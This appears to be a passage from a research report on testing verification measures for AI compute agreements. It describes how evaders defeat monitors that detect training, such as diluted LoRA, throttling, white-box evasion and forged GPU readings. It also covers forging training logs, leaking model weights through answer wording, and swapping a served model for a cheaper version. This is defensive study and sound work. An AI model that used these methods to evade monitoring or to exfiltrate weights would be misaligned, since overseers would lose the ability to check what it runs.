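The checklist also covers reporting. Testers should state the threat model, describe each attack and its settings, show how false alarms change with the threshold, plot attack success against the cheater's freedom, and release the code and the trained detector. The guide warns against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the best defences fail at least one.

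Still, the list can expose a bad test quickly. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies it to a published defence called Sabre. The designers had reported higher accuracy against a 100-step attack than against a one-step attack, and should have realised from this that the longer attack was faulty. They had also run several nearly identical attacks and no adaptive one. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

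### Common faults

Attacks borrowed from earlier work often have the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every label a dummy twin. Its designers train the classifier to assign altered images to the twin of the correct label, which the system then converts back to the correct label. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, is designed only to move an image away from its correct label, so it often moves the image to the twin and the attack fails. Accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack but fell to 29.52% when Yu and colleagues pushed images away from both the label and its twin.

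A test with too small a budget can miss a weakness completely. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the detector with the secret word, their attacking model did badly at first. Midway through its training it found a few texts that partly worked, then improved rapidly until it had a reliable attack. Testers who stopped early would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that more effort was pointless. Even doubling a very small budget might not have revealed the weakness.

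An automatic judge can also mislead the search, which may find inputs that score well without defeating the defence. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to make a model produce a certain phrase, and the score depended on how likely the model was to do so. The attacker found that repeating the phrase many times raised the score, but this was because language models tend to echo repeated text, and it revealed nothing about the defence. Automatic judges can also miss real successes, and the competition needed people to rule on appeals. In a test of a chip monitor, a program might record a successful evasion when the hidden training job had crashed, so somebody should check that the job produced a better model.

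Even an accurate count can credit the wrong component. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails, which are programs that screen requests before a language model answers them. Both the guardrail and the model can refuse a harmful request, and published results usually add the two together. Zhang and colleagues separated them for one guardrail that reads only text:

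| What the guardrail received | Its share of all refusals |
|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

A deployed guardrail would never receive the plain request, but the test software can supply it without the evaluators noticing. When the guardrail received it, attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. A power monitor would have a similar advantage if testers trimmed its recordings to start and end with the hidden job.

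The detection rate that a government relies on should come from people who gain nothing if the layer passes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that people who have worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe in, especially after the first attacks fail, and urges them to try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong. Roth and colleagues' test shows how a sincere attempt can still fall short. Money and reputation make this harder, as they may have done for the airports that tested their own screeners. Designers should still attack their own layer, since they know it best and can fix it easily at that stage.

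### Slow trials, scarce hardware and secret findings

If each trial takes a day, a verifier with two test racks can run about 60 trials a month. The typical successful search in Nasr and colleagues' agent tests took between 13 and 110 tries, so 60 might be enough for one search if chip monitors are no harder to evade than the defenses in those tests. That would leave almost no trials for repeat searches, and Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot from one run to the next.

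Testers can save live trials by first searching for evasion strategies on recordings, in a simulation or against a substitute detector, and then trying the best few on real equipment. An evasion that works on the substitute may fail on the original. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best attacks carried over from one image classifier to another typically succeed less than half the time. If every transferred strategy fails on the hardware, the testers have learned little about the layer and should use their remaining live trials to adjust the most promising strategies.

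Testing the parts separately also saves hardware. One team can feed recorded signals to the classifier while another studies the sensor's case and seals, and a third gives inspectors ambiguous alarms to see how they respond. The teams still need to run some trials of the full layer at the end, because a strategy that gets past the classifier may leave traces that an inspector would notice.

Image researchers publish their code so that others can check it, but publishing a working evasion of a treaty's monitoring system would show cheaters how to defeat it. A possible compromise is to publish the version tested, the threat model, the effort and the detection rate, and to give the methods only to those who can repair the layer. A small group of cleared reviewers could check the published figures. The two sides of an agreement may not want to share even that much. The inspected state's engineers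 probably know the hardware best, but a state that is thinking of cheating has a strong reason to keep its best method secret. The verifier therefore needs its own skilled testers and the same equipment. If a joint test finds only weak evasions, the verifier shouldn't treat that as proof that the inspected state has no better ones.

### When testers find nothing

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a way to check whether an attack that finds nothing is too weak. They modify the classifier slightly so that every test image has at least one permitted alteration that will fool it, then run the same attack on the modified version. If the attack often misses these known weaknesses, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

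Zimmermann and colleagues planted a weakness in each of thirteen published defences and checked whether the designers' original attack could find it. Stronger attacks had already beaten all thirteen defences or later did so. In eleven cases the original attack failed the check. One attack found the planted weakness for only 4% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues traced the problem to a coding error. With the error fixed and a longer search, the accuracy of the unmodified defence fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

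The check needs two versions when the defense uses a detector. In the first, the attack has to find a planted image that fools the classifier without setting off the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck, because the detector may rarely react in the modified problem. In the second, the attack therefore has to find an image that does set off the detector. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both. For one published detector, the original attack scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second, and it turned out to have ignored the detector. A tailored attack reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

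A verifier could do something similar with a physical layer by making one test unit less sensitive to a particular kind of workload without telling the testers. The gap must be neither too obvious nor harder to find than a real one. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a hard version, easing it until the attack succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random trial and error. Two flawed evaluations still passed their check, one because the designers had used a sound attack incorrectly and the other because the planted weakness was too easy to hit.

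Other evidence can make a failed search more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues only weakened the defence that used a separate detector for each label, but they gave reasons to think their estimate was close to its true strength. The defence and their attacks were both simple, so errors were less likely to go unnoticed, and doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. A larger static test is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion, yet an adversary may be able to find that failure directly.

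After a thorough search, a verifier can say that testers with a stated amount of knowledge, time and equipment found no strategy with a detection rate below a certain value, but the worst-case detection probability may still be lower. Successful evasions are easier to interpret, because even mediocre testers can prove that a layer is weak. Four of the improved attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined had beaten the real defences despite failing the planted-weakness check.

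## Monitors that try to tell AI training from other computing

In 2026, two pairs of researchers built prototype monitors meant to detect whether an AI chip is training a model or doing something else, and then tried to evade them. Each pair carried out part of the procedure just described.

### Why training matters and what trace it leaves

Many proposed rules apply to training, in which a developer builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, on large amounts of data. They apply less, or not at all, to inference, which means running a finished model. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Other proposals would restrict or ban large training runs but not inference. The same chips do both jobs, so a verifier can't tell from a register of chips and their locations which job they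 are doing. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the problem also arises within one country, because a developer could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies. Nobody could add up the pieces unless each company recognised training on its own machines.

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some examples and makes predictions, which is all that happens in inference. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors. In the optimiser update, the chip changes the parameters to reduce those errors. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running the model on it.

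The optimiser update is short, and its speed probably depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. During the update, the chip's current drops briefly and fluctuates in a different pattern. Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), found that this update distinguishes training most clearly from other computing. Chips that train a model together must also exchange results, which adds regular traffic between them.

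Simple rules of thumb do not separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 configurations of non-training AI work on one type of chip. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. Their monitor therefore also measures how a chip's activity changes over time.

### Nine readings, five rounds

Rahman and Tajdari's monitor uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips report through built-in software: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data flows in each direction between the chip and the host computer. None of these readings reveals the model or its data, so companies should find the monitoring easier to accept.

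The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to large data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

The monitor calculates 166 statistics from a window of readings, usually 30 seconds long, and classifies them with two random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. The first forest determines whether the work is AI, and the second determines whether it is training or inference. The second forest uses the variation in power and memory use but not their absolute levels, so an evader gains little by copying the levels typical of inference.

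The researchers played both sides. In each round they designed evasions aimed at the monitor's known weaknesses, then retrained the monitor with the new examples. In the fifth round the evader could also examine the monitor's internals. By the end they had twenty families of evasion, with these detection rates:

| Round and type of evasion | Original monitor | Monitor from the round before | Retrained with this evasion | Retrained with this evasion left out |
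|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulating how busy the chip is | 6–96% | Same as original | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2. Reducing memory use, imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3. Disguising training as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined methods, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
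| 5. White-box | Not tested | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The original monitor was trained only on undisguised work. It classified 97.6% of new ordinary workloads correctly, but it caught one of the first evasions only 6% of the time. The monitor from the previous round was trained on the earlier evasions but none of the new ones. The last two columns both describe the monitor after it was retrained in response to the round. In one, its training data included the evasion it was tested on. In the other, a held-out-strategy test, the data included all evasions up to that point except the one it was tested on.

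To choose one number from this table, a verifier has to decide who will move last. If the cheater studies the monitor in use and acts before the verifier can respond, the closest figure is the lower end of the range in the "round before" column. Over the five rounds, that figure was 6%, 20%, 48%, 71% and then 6% again. Anyone who stopped after the fourth round could have concluded that the verifier was winning, but the gain disappeared when the evader could see how the monitor worked.

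The 100% column applies if the verifier moves last, after learning about an evasion that the cheater keeps using. The verifier could do this even after the violation is over, since nine numbers a second take little storage and it could keep the recordings for years, then run a better monitor on them. But it would first need labelled examples of the evasion from its own testers, an informant or an investigation.

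The 100% result is static because the test consists of strategies that the designers already know, and it may not hold against a cheater who can still change methods. It does show that all twenty families left enough trace of training in the readings for the monitor to learn to recognise it.

The last column covers an intermediate case, in which the cheater invents a new strategy without studying the retrained monitor. No evader examined the final monitor, and Rahman and Tajdari say more white-box rounds are needed to learn whether monitors gradually become resistant or an evader with inside knowledge can always win.

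### The average over twenty families

When Rahman and Tajdari left out each family in turn, the monitor caught an average of 92.2% of the disguised training. It caught at least 90% in fifteen of the families and less in these five:

| Family left out of the training data | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| White-box, small updates mixed with inference | 42.6% |
| Training that keeps the chip lightly loaded | 59.1% |
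| Automatic control of how busy the chip looks | 80.4% |
| Training diluted with inference | 87.3% |
| White-box, full-model training mixed with inference | 87.4% |

The average reflects the tester's mix of evasions, but a cheater can choose the evasion with the lowest figure, which is about 50 percentage points below the average. White-box evasions make up only two of the twenty families, so they have little effect on the average. The lowest figure is itself an average over three variants of the evasion, so the monitor caught at least one variant no more than 42.6% of the time.

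The small updates in that family come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to modify an existing model by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. Because so few parameters change, each update produces a weaker signal.

Gargiulo and Kulp give Rahman and Tajdari's held-out average as 98.2%, but that was the accuracy for the whole collection, with no strategy held out. This replaces the result of a harder test with that of an easier one, and a government comparing monitors could easily make the same mistake.

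### A probe outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip, clamping a current probe around the cables that power a single NVIDIA H200 and sampling it about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI activity. Their monitor, also a pair of random forests, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

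They then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four types of evasion. For each type, the table gives the detection rates of a monitor trained without any evasions and of one trained on the other three types. The last column gives the loss of training speed compared with full training of the same model.

| Type of evasion | No evasions seen | Other three types seen | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
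| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, after the researchers added a rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

(The detection figures are 95% intervals over the seventeen models. The speed figures come from four of them.)

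When the monitor was trained on three of the four types of evasion and tested on the fourth, diluted LoRA often escaped detection, but the other types rarely did. When it was trained on all four types and tested on a new language model, it detected diluted LoRA 86–100% of the time, so new evasions reduced detection more than new models did.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes evasion much harder, because Rahman and Tajdari caught the hardest type of evasion they tested only 42.6% of the time, even with longer recordings. But Rahman and Tajdari's evader had studied the monitor, while Gargiulo and Kulp tested general attempts to make training look like inference. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much from the weaker evader.

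The losses of speed are among the few measurements of how much extra time or hardware evasion requires. A loss of 69% means that training takes a little over three times as long, or needs a little over three times as many chips. A loss of 34%, the figure for diluted LoRA on the largest of the four models, means about one and a half times. Either loss might deter a company in a commercial race but not a government that considers the project essential. A larger loss also doesn't guarantee better concealment, since splitting up the update reduced speed by as much as 56% and never worked.

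Diluted LoRA is the hardest evasion to detect, but it also limits what the cheater can do, because LoRA can't change a model as freely as full training can. The verifier could perhaps leave it out of the threat model if an agreement is meant to stop anyone from building a new frontier model, but it is probably the first thing to test if the agreement is meant to stop people from adapting existing models for dangerous purposes.

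### The rule that raised detection to 98%

Gargiulo and Kulp's monitor missed diluted LoRA because its statistics describe the whole five-second recording, and a very short event hardly changes them. They therefore added what they call a rescue rule. If the monitor labels a recording as inference but the recording contains a brief, deep drop in current with the low-frequency pattern of an optimiser update, the rule changes the label to training.

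The researchers set the rule's threshold using only recordings of ordinary work, not the disguised runs, so that it would not relabel any of the inference or non-AI recordings. However, they got the idea for the rule from looking at diluted LoRA, so diluted LoRA was no longer really a held-out evasion. They also did not try to evade the new rule, so by Athalye and colleagues' definition, the 98–100% is a static result for a new version of the monitor. Hosseini and colleagues' repaired image detector also looked much better until they attacked it.

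The rescue rule may hold up better than that repair did, because it looks for a phase that training requires. The obvious next experiment is to test whether an evader could disguise that phase without giving up too much. The rule may also raise more false alarms than it first appeared to. It added none on the recordings used to set its threshold, but it added some when Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold on one part of the collection and tested the rule on the rest.

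Kimpson later ran Rahman and Tajdari's two published monitors on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained without evasions missed a run in which training shared the chip with inference. The version hardened against evasions caught that run and two similar ones, but it also labelled every recording of prefill, the stage at which a language model reads a user's prompt, as training. A verifier using it would get constant alarms from an ordinary chatbot service. Kimpson used a much smaller model and a much lower sampling rate, so drift may explain part of the problem. Still, retraining a monitor on evasions can make it more likely to flag any workload as training. Rahman and Tajdari's table of results by round doesn't give false-alarm rates for the retrained versions, so their results don't rule out a similar effect.

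Kimpson's own monitor learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it doesn't need to recognise training. An evader has to make training resemble a particular declared job, which should be harder than making it look unlike training. The high detection rates reported earlier for this monitor came from tests on evasions that nobody had adapted to it, and those tests did not include diluted LoRA.

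A cheater could also attack this approach by tampering with the recordings from which the monitor learns. When Kimpson mixed a small share of training into them, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to ensure that no training takes place during the recording, and later test the monitor on known examples of training that resemble what a cheater might hide.

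### Does energy favour the defender?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that "defenders are structurally favored", partly because training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. An evader can spread that energy out or do less training but can't avoid it. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important to monitors as evaders learn to defeat the other signals.

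The argument is right about the energy, but a power meter doesn't tell the verifier how much text the chip processed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss. The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the values it is processing and the voltage. Suppose that the declared work could honestly have used anything from *r*₁ to *r*₂ joules per operation. The verifier then has to accept any total up to the higher figure. A cheater who does the declared work at the lower figure can spend the difference on something else:

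hidden operations ≤ [(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × declared operations + Δ*E*] ÷ *r*ₕ.

Here Δ*E* is the uncertainty about how much energy the machine uses for purposes other than computing, and *r*ₕ is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On NVIDIA's A100 chip, the declared work could use from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation, and a hidden operation could use as little as 0.51. If every condition favored the cheater at once, the hidden work could amount to at most 1.16 times the machine's capacity over the same period. (The figure can be above one because it counts capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one.) Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions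 and impose several other restrictions, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

These figures concern the total amount of computing, while Rahman and Tajdari's monitor also uses the timing of the readings, so the figures don't contradict its detection rates. But they show that a simple energy budget leaves a lot of room for cheating unless the verifier knows much more about the declared work.

### Training on several chips at once

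Rahman and Tajdari consider their multi-GPU results the most relevant, because large models need many chips. Their monitor caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training in each of the four multi-GPU families, even when its training data excluded the tested family. A plausible explanation is that chips training together have to communicate, so the evader has to disguise that traffic as well as each chip's activity.

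However, the four families are closely related, so when the researchers left one out, the monitor could still learn from the other three. Before it had trained on any of them, its detection rate for at least one of these evasions was as low as 71%. None of the four came from the white-box round, which worsened the single-GPU results by far the most. The experiments also used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and evasions written with standard software tools. The researchers did not test custom low-level code, which would give an evader finer control over the chip. The 99.6% figure is therefore not yet an estimate of how often the monitor would catch a state that has studied it, though it would be reasonable to expect multi-GPU training to be harder to hide.

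A further result in the defender's favour comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who used a smart plug to measure the power that a desktop computer drew from the wall during 49 workloads and compared it with the power that its GPU reported. The difference was 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts for four families of evasion, because those evasions kept the computer's main processor busy. A wall meter would have detected this extra power, which the GPU's own readings did not include. The evasions were not designed to fool a wall meter, so this too is a static result, but it suggests that a second, independent sensor would make evasion harder.

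### If the operator can forge the readings

All of Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates assume that the monitor receives the true readings. An operator who can replace those readings doesn't need to disguise the training. The operator could record readings while the chip does permitted work and replay them while it trains a model. Retraining the monitor would not help, because the replayed readings really do come from permitted work.

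Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and list three protections that a real system would need. The hardware has to stop the operator from altering the readings, sign them so that nobody can substitute others on the way to the verifier, and confirm that the monitoring software is genuine. If these protections fail, the worst-case detection probability could be close to zero, regardless of the table's results for the twenty families. The claim that defenders are favoured therefore applies only once somebody has solved a separate problem in hardware security.

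In a later project description on the research-funding site Manifund, Rahman writes that vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's software and in any operating system that runs alongside the AI work could let an evader forge the system's readings. The new project will use external sensors, including microphones, a thermal camera, magnetic sensors and a current probe.

An external probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's takes measurements without using the operator's software. The verifier then has to protect the probe and its cable, probably with inspectors on site. If the verifier relies on seals between visits, the seals would have to be better than the ones Johnston's teams defeated.

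Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence of what a chip is doing that doesn't depend on trusting the chip or its host computer. They warn that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the chip's readings, and that attackers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves meant to prevent such tampering. Their verifier instead sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work.

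The tests used four types of puzzle. The first requires a search that the chip can split among thousands of parallel processes. The second requires a long chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order. The third requires multiplying large tables of numbers, which uses the same circuits as most AI work. In the fourth, which tests memory, the verifier fills most of the chip's fast memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks a question that the chip can answer quickly only if the data are still there.

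On an NVIDIA H100 holding 60 gigabytes of this data, moving it to the host's slower memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit beside the data, so the delay revealed the model. An operator could keep the data in place to pass the test, but the model would then run more slowly. The memory test uses little power, but it takes up memory that honest operators would want for their own work. The other three puzzles use more power, and running them continuously slows down legitimate work.

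The puzzles can show that a chip is in use, but not what it is running. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside inference and did not try to distinguish inference from training. They did not measure false alarms or missed detections, and they describe the results as rough indicators of use, not as full protection against an adversary. They also accept the risk that another GPU of the same model might solve the puzzles in place of the one under test. That may be tolerable for a cloud contract, but a state with undeclared chips could use one of them to solve the puzzles while the declared chip trains a model.

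## Checks on claims about training runs and model outputs

A power monitor may show that a chip is training a model, but not whether it is the model the operator declared. An operator who convincingly reports a harmless training run that never happened can use the chips that supposedly did the work for something else. Verifiers therefore need to check the declarations themselves, which they could do by repeating parts of the declared work, testing the answers a model gives, or having the chip sign a statement of what it ran. Researchers have tried all three, but the early evaluations of each left out something that a determined cheater could do.

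### Logs of a training run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to show who had trained a model. The developer saves the model's parameters every *k* steps and records the data and settings for the steps in between. The verifier starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two generally differ a little because computers round numbers differently and the errors build up, so the verifier accepts any distance below a tolerance, *δ*. To save work, it repeats only the steps between the few pairs of consecutive checkpoints that differ most in each pass through the data, where Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to show.

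They considered a thief who has the finished model but not the training log. They claimed that forging a log would take the thief at least as much work as training the model honestly. They could not prove this, but they tried several kinds of forgery, including running the training backwards from the finished parameters, and none took less work.

Another team then published a forgery that required less computation, with checkpoints so close together that the errors fell within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included the original designers, re-examined it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that it worked only because the forgery's inventors had let the thief choose the checkpoint interval *k*, which the verifier is supposed to set. In one of the inventors' tests, the parameters could be off by 10% after 100 steps. When Fang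 and colleagues made *k* and the tolerance *δ* ten times smaller, the forgery failed. A verifier could easily have concluded that stricter settings had solved the problem.

Fang and colleagues then produced a forgery that works at any setting. It exploits the same weakness, a fixed tolerance, by keeping every logged change far smaller than *δ*. It involves no training, and each logged change takes less computation than running the model once. The forged log passed even when the verifier repeated every step. In a second type of forgery, the thief does honest work only for the changes that the verifier will select under its published rule. The verifier checked the five largest changes in each pass through the data, which were always honest, and did not check the forged ones.

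Lowering *δ* further would make the verifier reject honest logs. Fang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that depends on the size of the change. If *g* is the logged change and *g*′ the repeated one, the verifier accepts the step when

‖*g* − *g*′‖ < min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖).

A tiny change then gets only a tiny allowance for error, and the two changes must point in directions less than 60 degrees apart. This rule stopped every forgery known at the time. But those forgeries were all designed to beat the old rule, so this was only a static test of the new one. Fang and colleagues don't claim that the new rule is secure.

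They argue that nobody can prove such a scheme secure "without further understanding of optimization in deep learning". A proof would need answers to three questions:

- *How much do honest runs vary?* The rounding error depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. Fang and colleagues prove that a tightest workable tolerance exists for each step, but nobody knows how to calculate it.
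- *Can a few steps vouch for the rest?* Checking a subset is safe only if any forged step would cause at least one step in that subset to fail.
- *Does having the finished model make it cheaper to construct a valid route to it?* If so, a thief could produce a log that passes every check because every step in it is genuine.

On the last question, the practical evidence so far favours the verifier. Fang and colleagues trained the same small network repeatedly, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The finished networks were 71 units apart on average, while the parameters of a single network measured about 55 units in total. A thief is therefore very unlikely to arrive at the stolen model just by training again.

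A state trying to hide a training run has an easier task than the thief, because its fake log doesn't have to end in a particular model. The log only has to account believably for the chips' time, though the verifier may also ask for a finished, working model.

### What has come since

*SEDULity* (2025) describes a later version of proof-of-learning in which the verifier picks the stages to repeat at random, so that a forger can't predict them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does much of the checking during training. A program on the developer's machine replays a random 1% of the updates and writes a signed record of every update, with a fingerprint of the parameters before and after it and a code for the data. With this system, training a model with two billion parameters took at most 19% longer. In tests, the system almost always caught secret additions,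 removals and substitutions of training data once they were large enough to plant unwanted behaviour in the model.

Liu and Sharma also ran an adaptive test of the fingerprint. They assumed a cheater who knows exactly how the fingerprint works and trains the finished model to behave differently on chosen text while keeping the fingerprint the same. On a model with 100 million parameters, every altered version they plotted failed the check.

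The recording program is the more likely weak point. It runs on the developer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge, extract or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for public leaderboards of research results, for which they built the system, but a state would have years to reverse-engineer the program. A cryptographic proof of every update would remove the need for the assumption, but the proofs they mention take up to a second per update for a model with only ten million parameters.

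### Replaying a model's answers

Inference is easier to replay than training because it does not change the parameters. The verifier can therefore check each answer separately, and errors do not build up over thousands of updates.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use replay to guard against theft of a model's parameters. Someone who has taken over a company's server could smuggle the parameters out by encoding them in the wording of ordinary answers. The same check can reveal whether an answer came from the declared model.

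A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. A verifier who knows the seed that generates the random numbers can rerun the model and should get the same token. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, so the verifier has to accept any token within a set margin of the one the rerun picks. If *A* tokens are acceptable at some position, the thief can send up to log₂*A* bits of hidden information by choosing among them, which is zero bits when only one token is acceptable.

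With ordinary chat prompts, there was nearly always just one acceptable token. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that on a model with 30 billion parameters, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel. The theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long as the theoretical minimum. In their example, a one-terabyte model that could leak out in a day would take over 200 days. (They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.)

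This thief controls the server but takes the prompts as they come. In practice, an accomplice could simply send prompts to the service like any other customer. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, therefore tested three kinds of prompt meant to make a model's output as unpredictable as possible. The strongest kind disrupted the text at the level of single characters and scripts:

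| Model | Slowdown with ordinary prompts | Slowdown with the strongest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 201 times | 106 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 254 times | 117 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 252 times | 93 times |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 186 times | 104 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 146 times | 60 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 248 times | 118 times |

The formula for the leak still holds, but the estimate of *A* was too low. Rinberg and colleagues measured *A* on ordinary traffic, where the model usually assigns most of the probability to one token. When many tokens are almost equally likely, a fixed margin accepts more of them.

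The theft became 1.8 to 2.7 times faster, depending on the model. The lowest figure, 60, is partly due to a low starting point. Kezins measured only 146 with ordinary prompts on what appears to be the same model for which Rinberg and colleagues reported more than 200.

This gap is much smaller than most of those in the language-model tests, where adaptive attacks often made a near-perfect defence nearly useless. Even at a slowdown of 60, the one-terabyte model would take two months to leak. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth having. The thief would also have to fill the server's traffic with gibberish, which the company might well notice.

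Kezins designed the prompts in advance and did not search for better ones. One of the three kinds, very short prompts, backfired. It made the smaller models more predictable and raised the slowdown to as much as 352. An automated search would probably find prompts that bring the slowdown below 60.

Kezins proposes adjusting the margin to the model's uncertainty at each position, but does not test this. A tighter margin where many tokens are nearly tied would presumably also cause more false alarms, since that is where rounding errors in honest runs change the result.

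### Replay without a margin

A verifier who could reproduce the rounding errors exactly would not need a margin. Two months before Kezins's study, Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that exact reproduction is often possible.

Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the order in which it adds them looks random to someone who doesn't know how it divided the work. Cankaya found that five things nearly always determine the order:

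- the model of chip;
- the exact parameters of the AI model;
- the way the operator splits the model across chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together.

When these stayed the same, repeated runs on NVIDIA chips matched to the last bit, with no loss of speed. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need to own the same hardware. In one test, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values.

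If an answer has to match exactly, unpredictable prompts no longer help the thief. The verifier then depends on the operator's record being true. The operator has most reason to lie about batch size, because adding unreported requests to a batch could hide work. The extra requests would usually change the rounding and expose the lie, but Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results. When a model was processing a text of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference. Some newer software also makes results independent of batch size by design. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on batch size.

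An adaptive test of exact replay should probably start with these gaps. Cankaya's experiments so far show that a verifier can reproduce honest results, but not that it would catch a dishonest one. They also cover only inference. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does, although some leading developers already prefer alternatives. If those alternatives became standard, exact replay might also remove the tolerance that the forgers of training logs exploited.

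### A different model behind the same name

Replay requires the operator's cooperation. A customer of an online AI service usually sees only the text the service returns, and has to use that text to work out whether the company is running the model it advertises. The company can save money by substituting a smaller model, or an 8-bit or 4-bit version that stores the parameters less precisely. A regulator would have a similar problem if a company submitted one model for safety tests and sold access to another.

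Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared the main tests:

| Test | If the provider always serves an 8-bit version | If the provider adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | 49–52% accuracy, no better than guessing | Little left to lose |
| Ask the model what it is | It gives its family name but not its size or precision | A hidden instruction can make it give another name |
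| Compare its benchmark scores | Scores are almost the same | Mixing in the real model brings them closer still |
| Compare many answers with the real model's (equality testing) | Detects some large models, but rarely small ones | Detection falls to about 5% when the provider substitutes 20% of the time |
| Compare the probabilities it gives each token | The strongest signal from software, though differences in equipment blur it | The provider can withhold them, or send real ones only to suspected testers |
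| Have secure hardware certify the model | Detects the change if the hardware is sound | The provider has to defeat the hardware |

The 5% in the equality-testing row equals the false-alarm rate, so the verifier learns nothing from the test. The style classifier is a good example of a test that works well on easy cases. Its designers had reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart.

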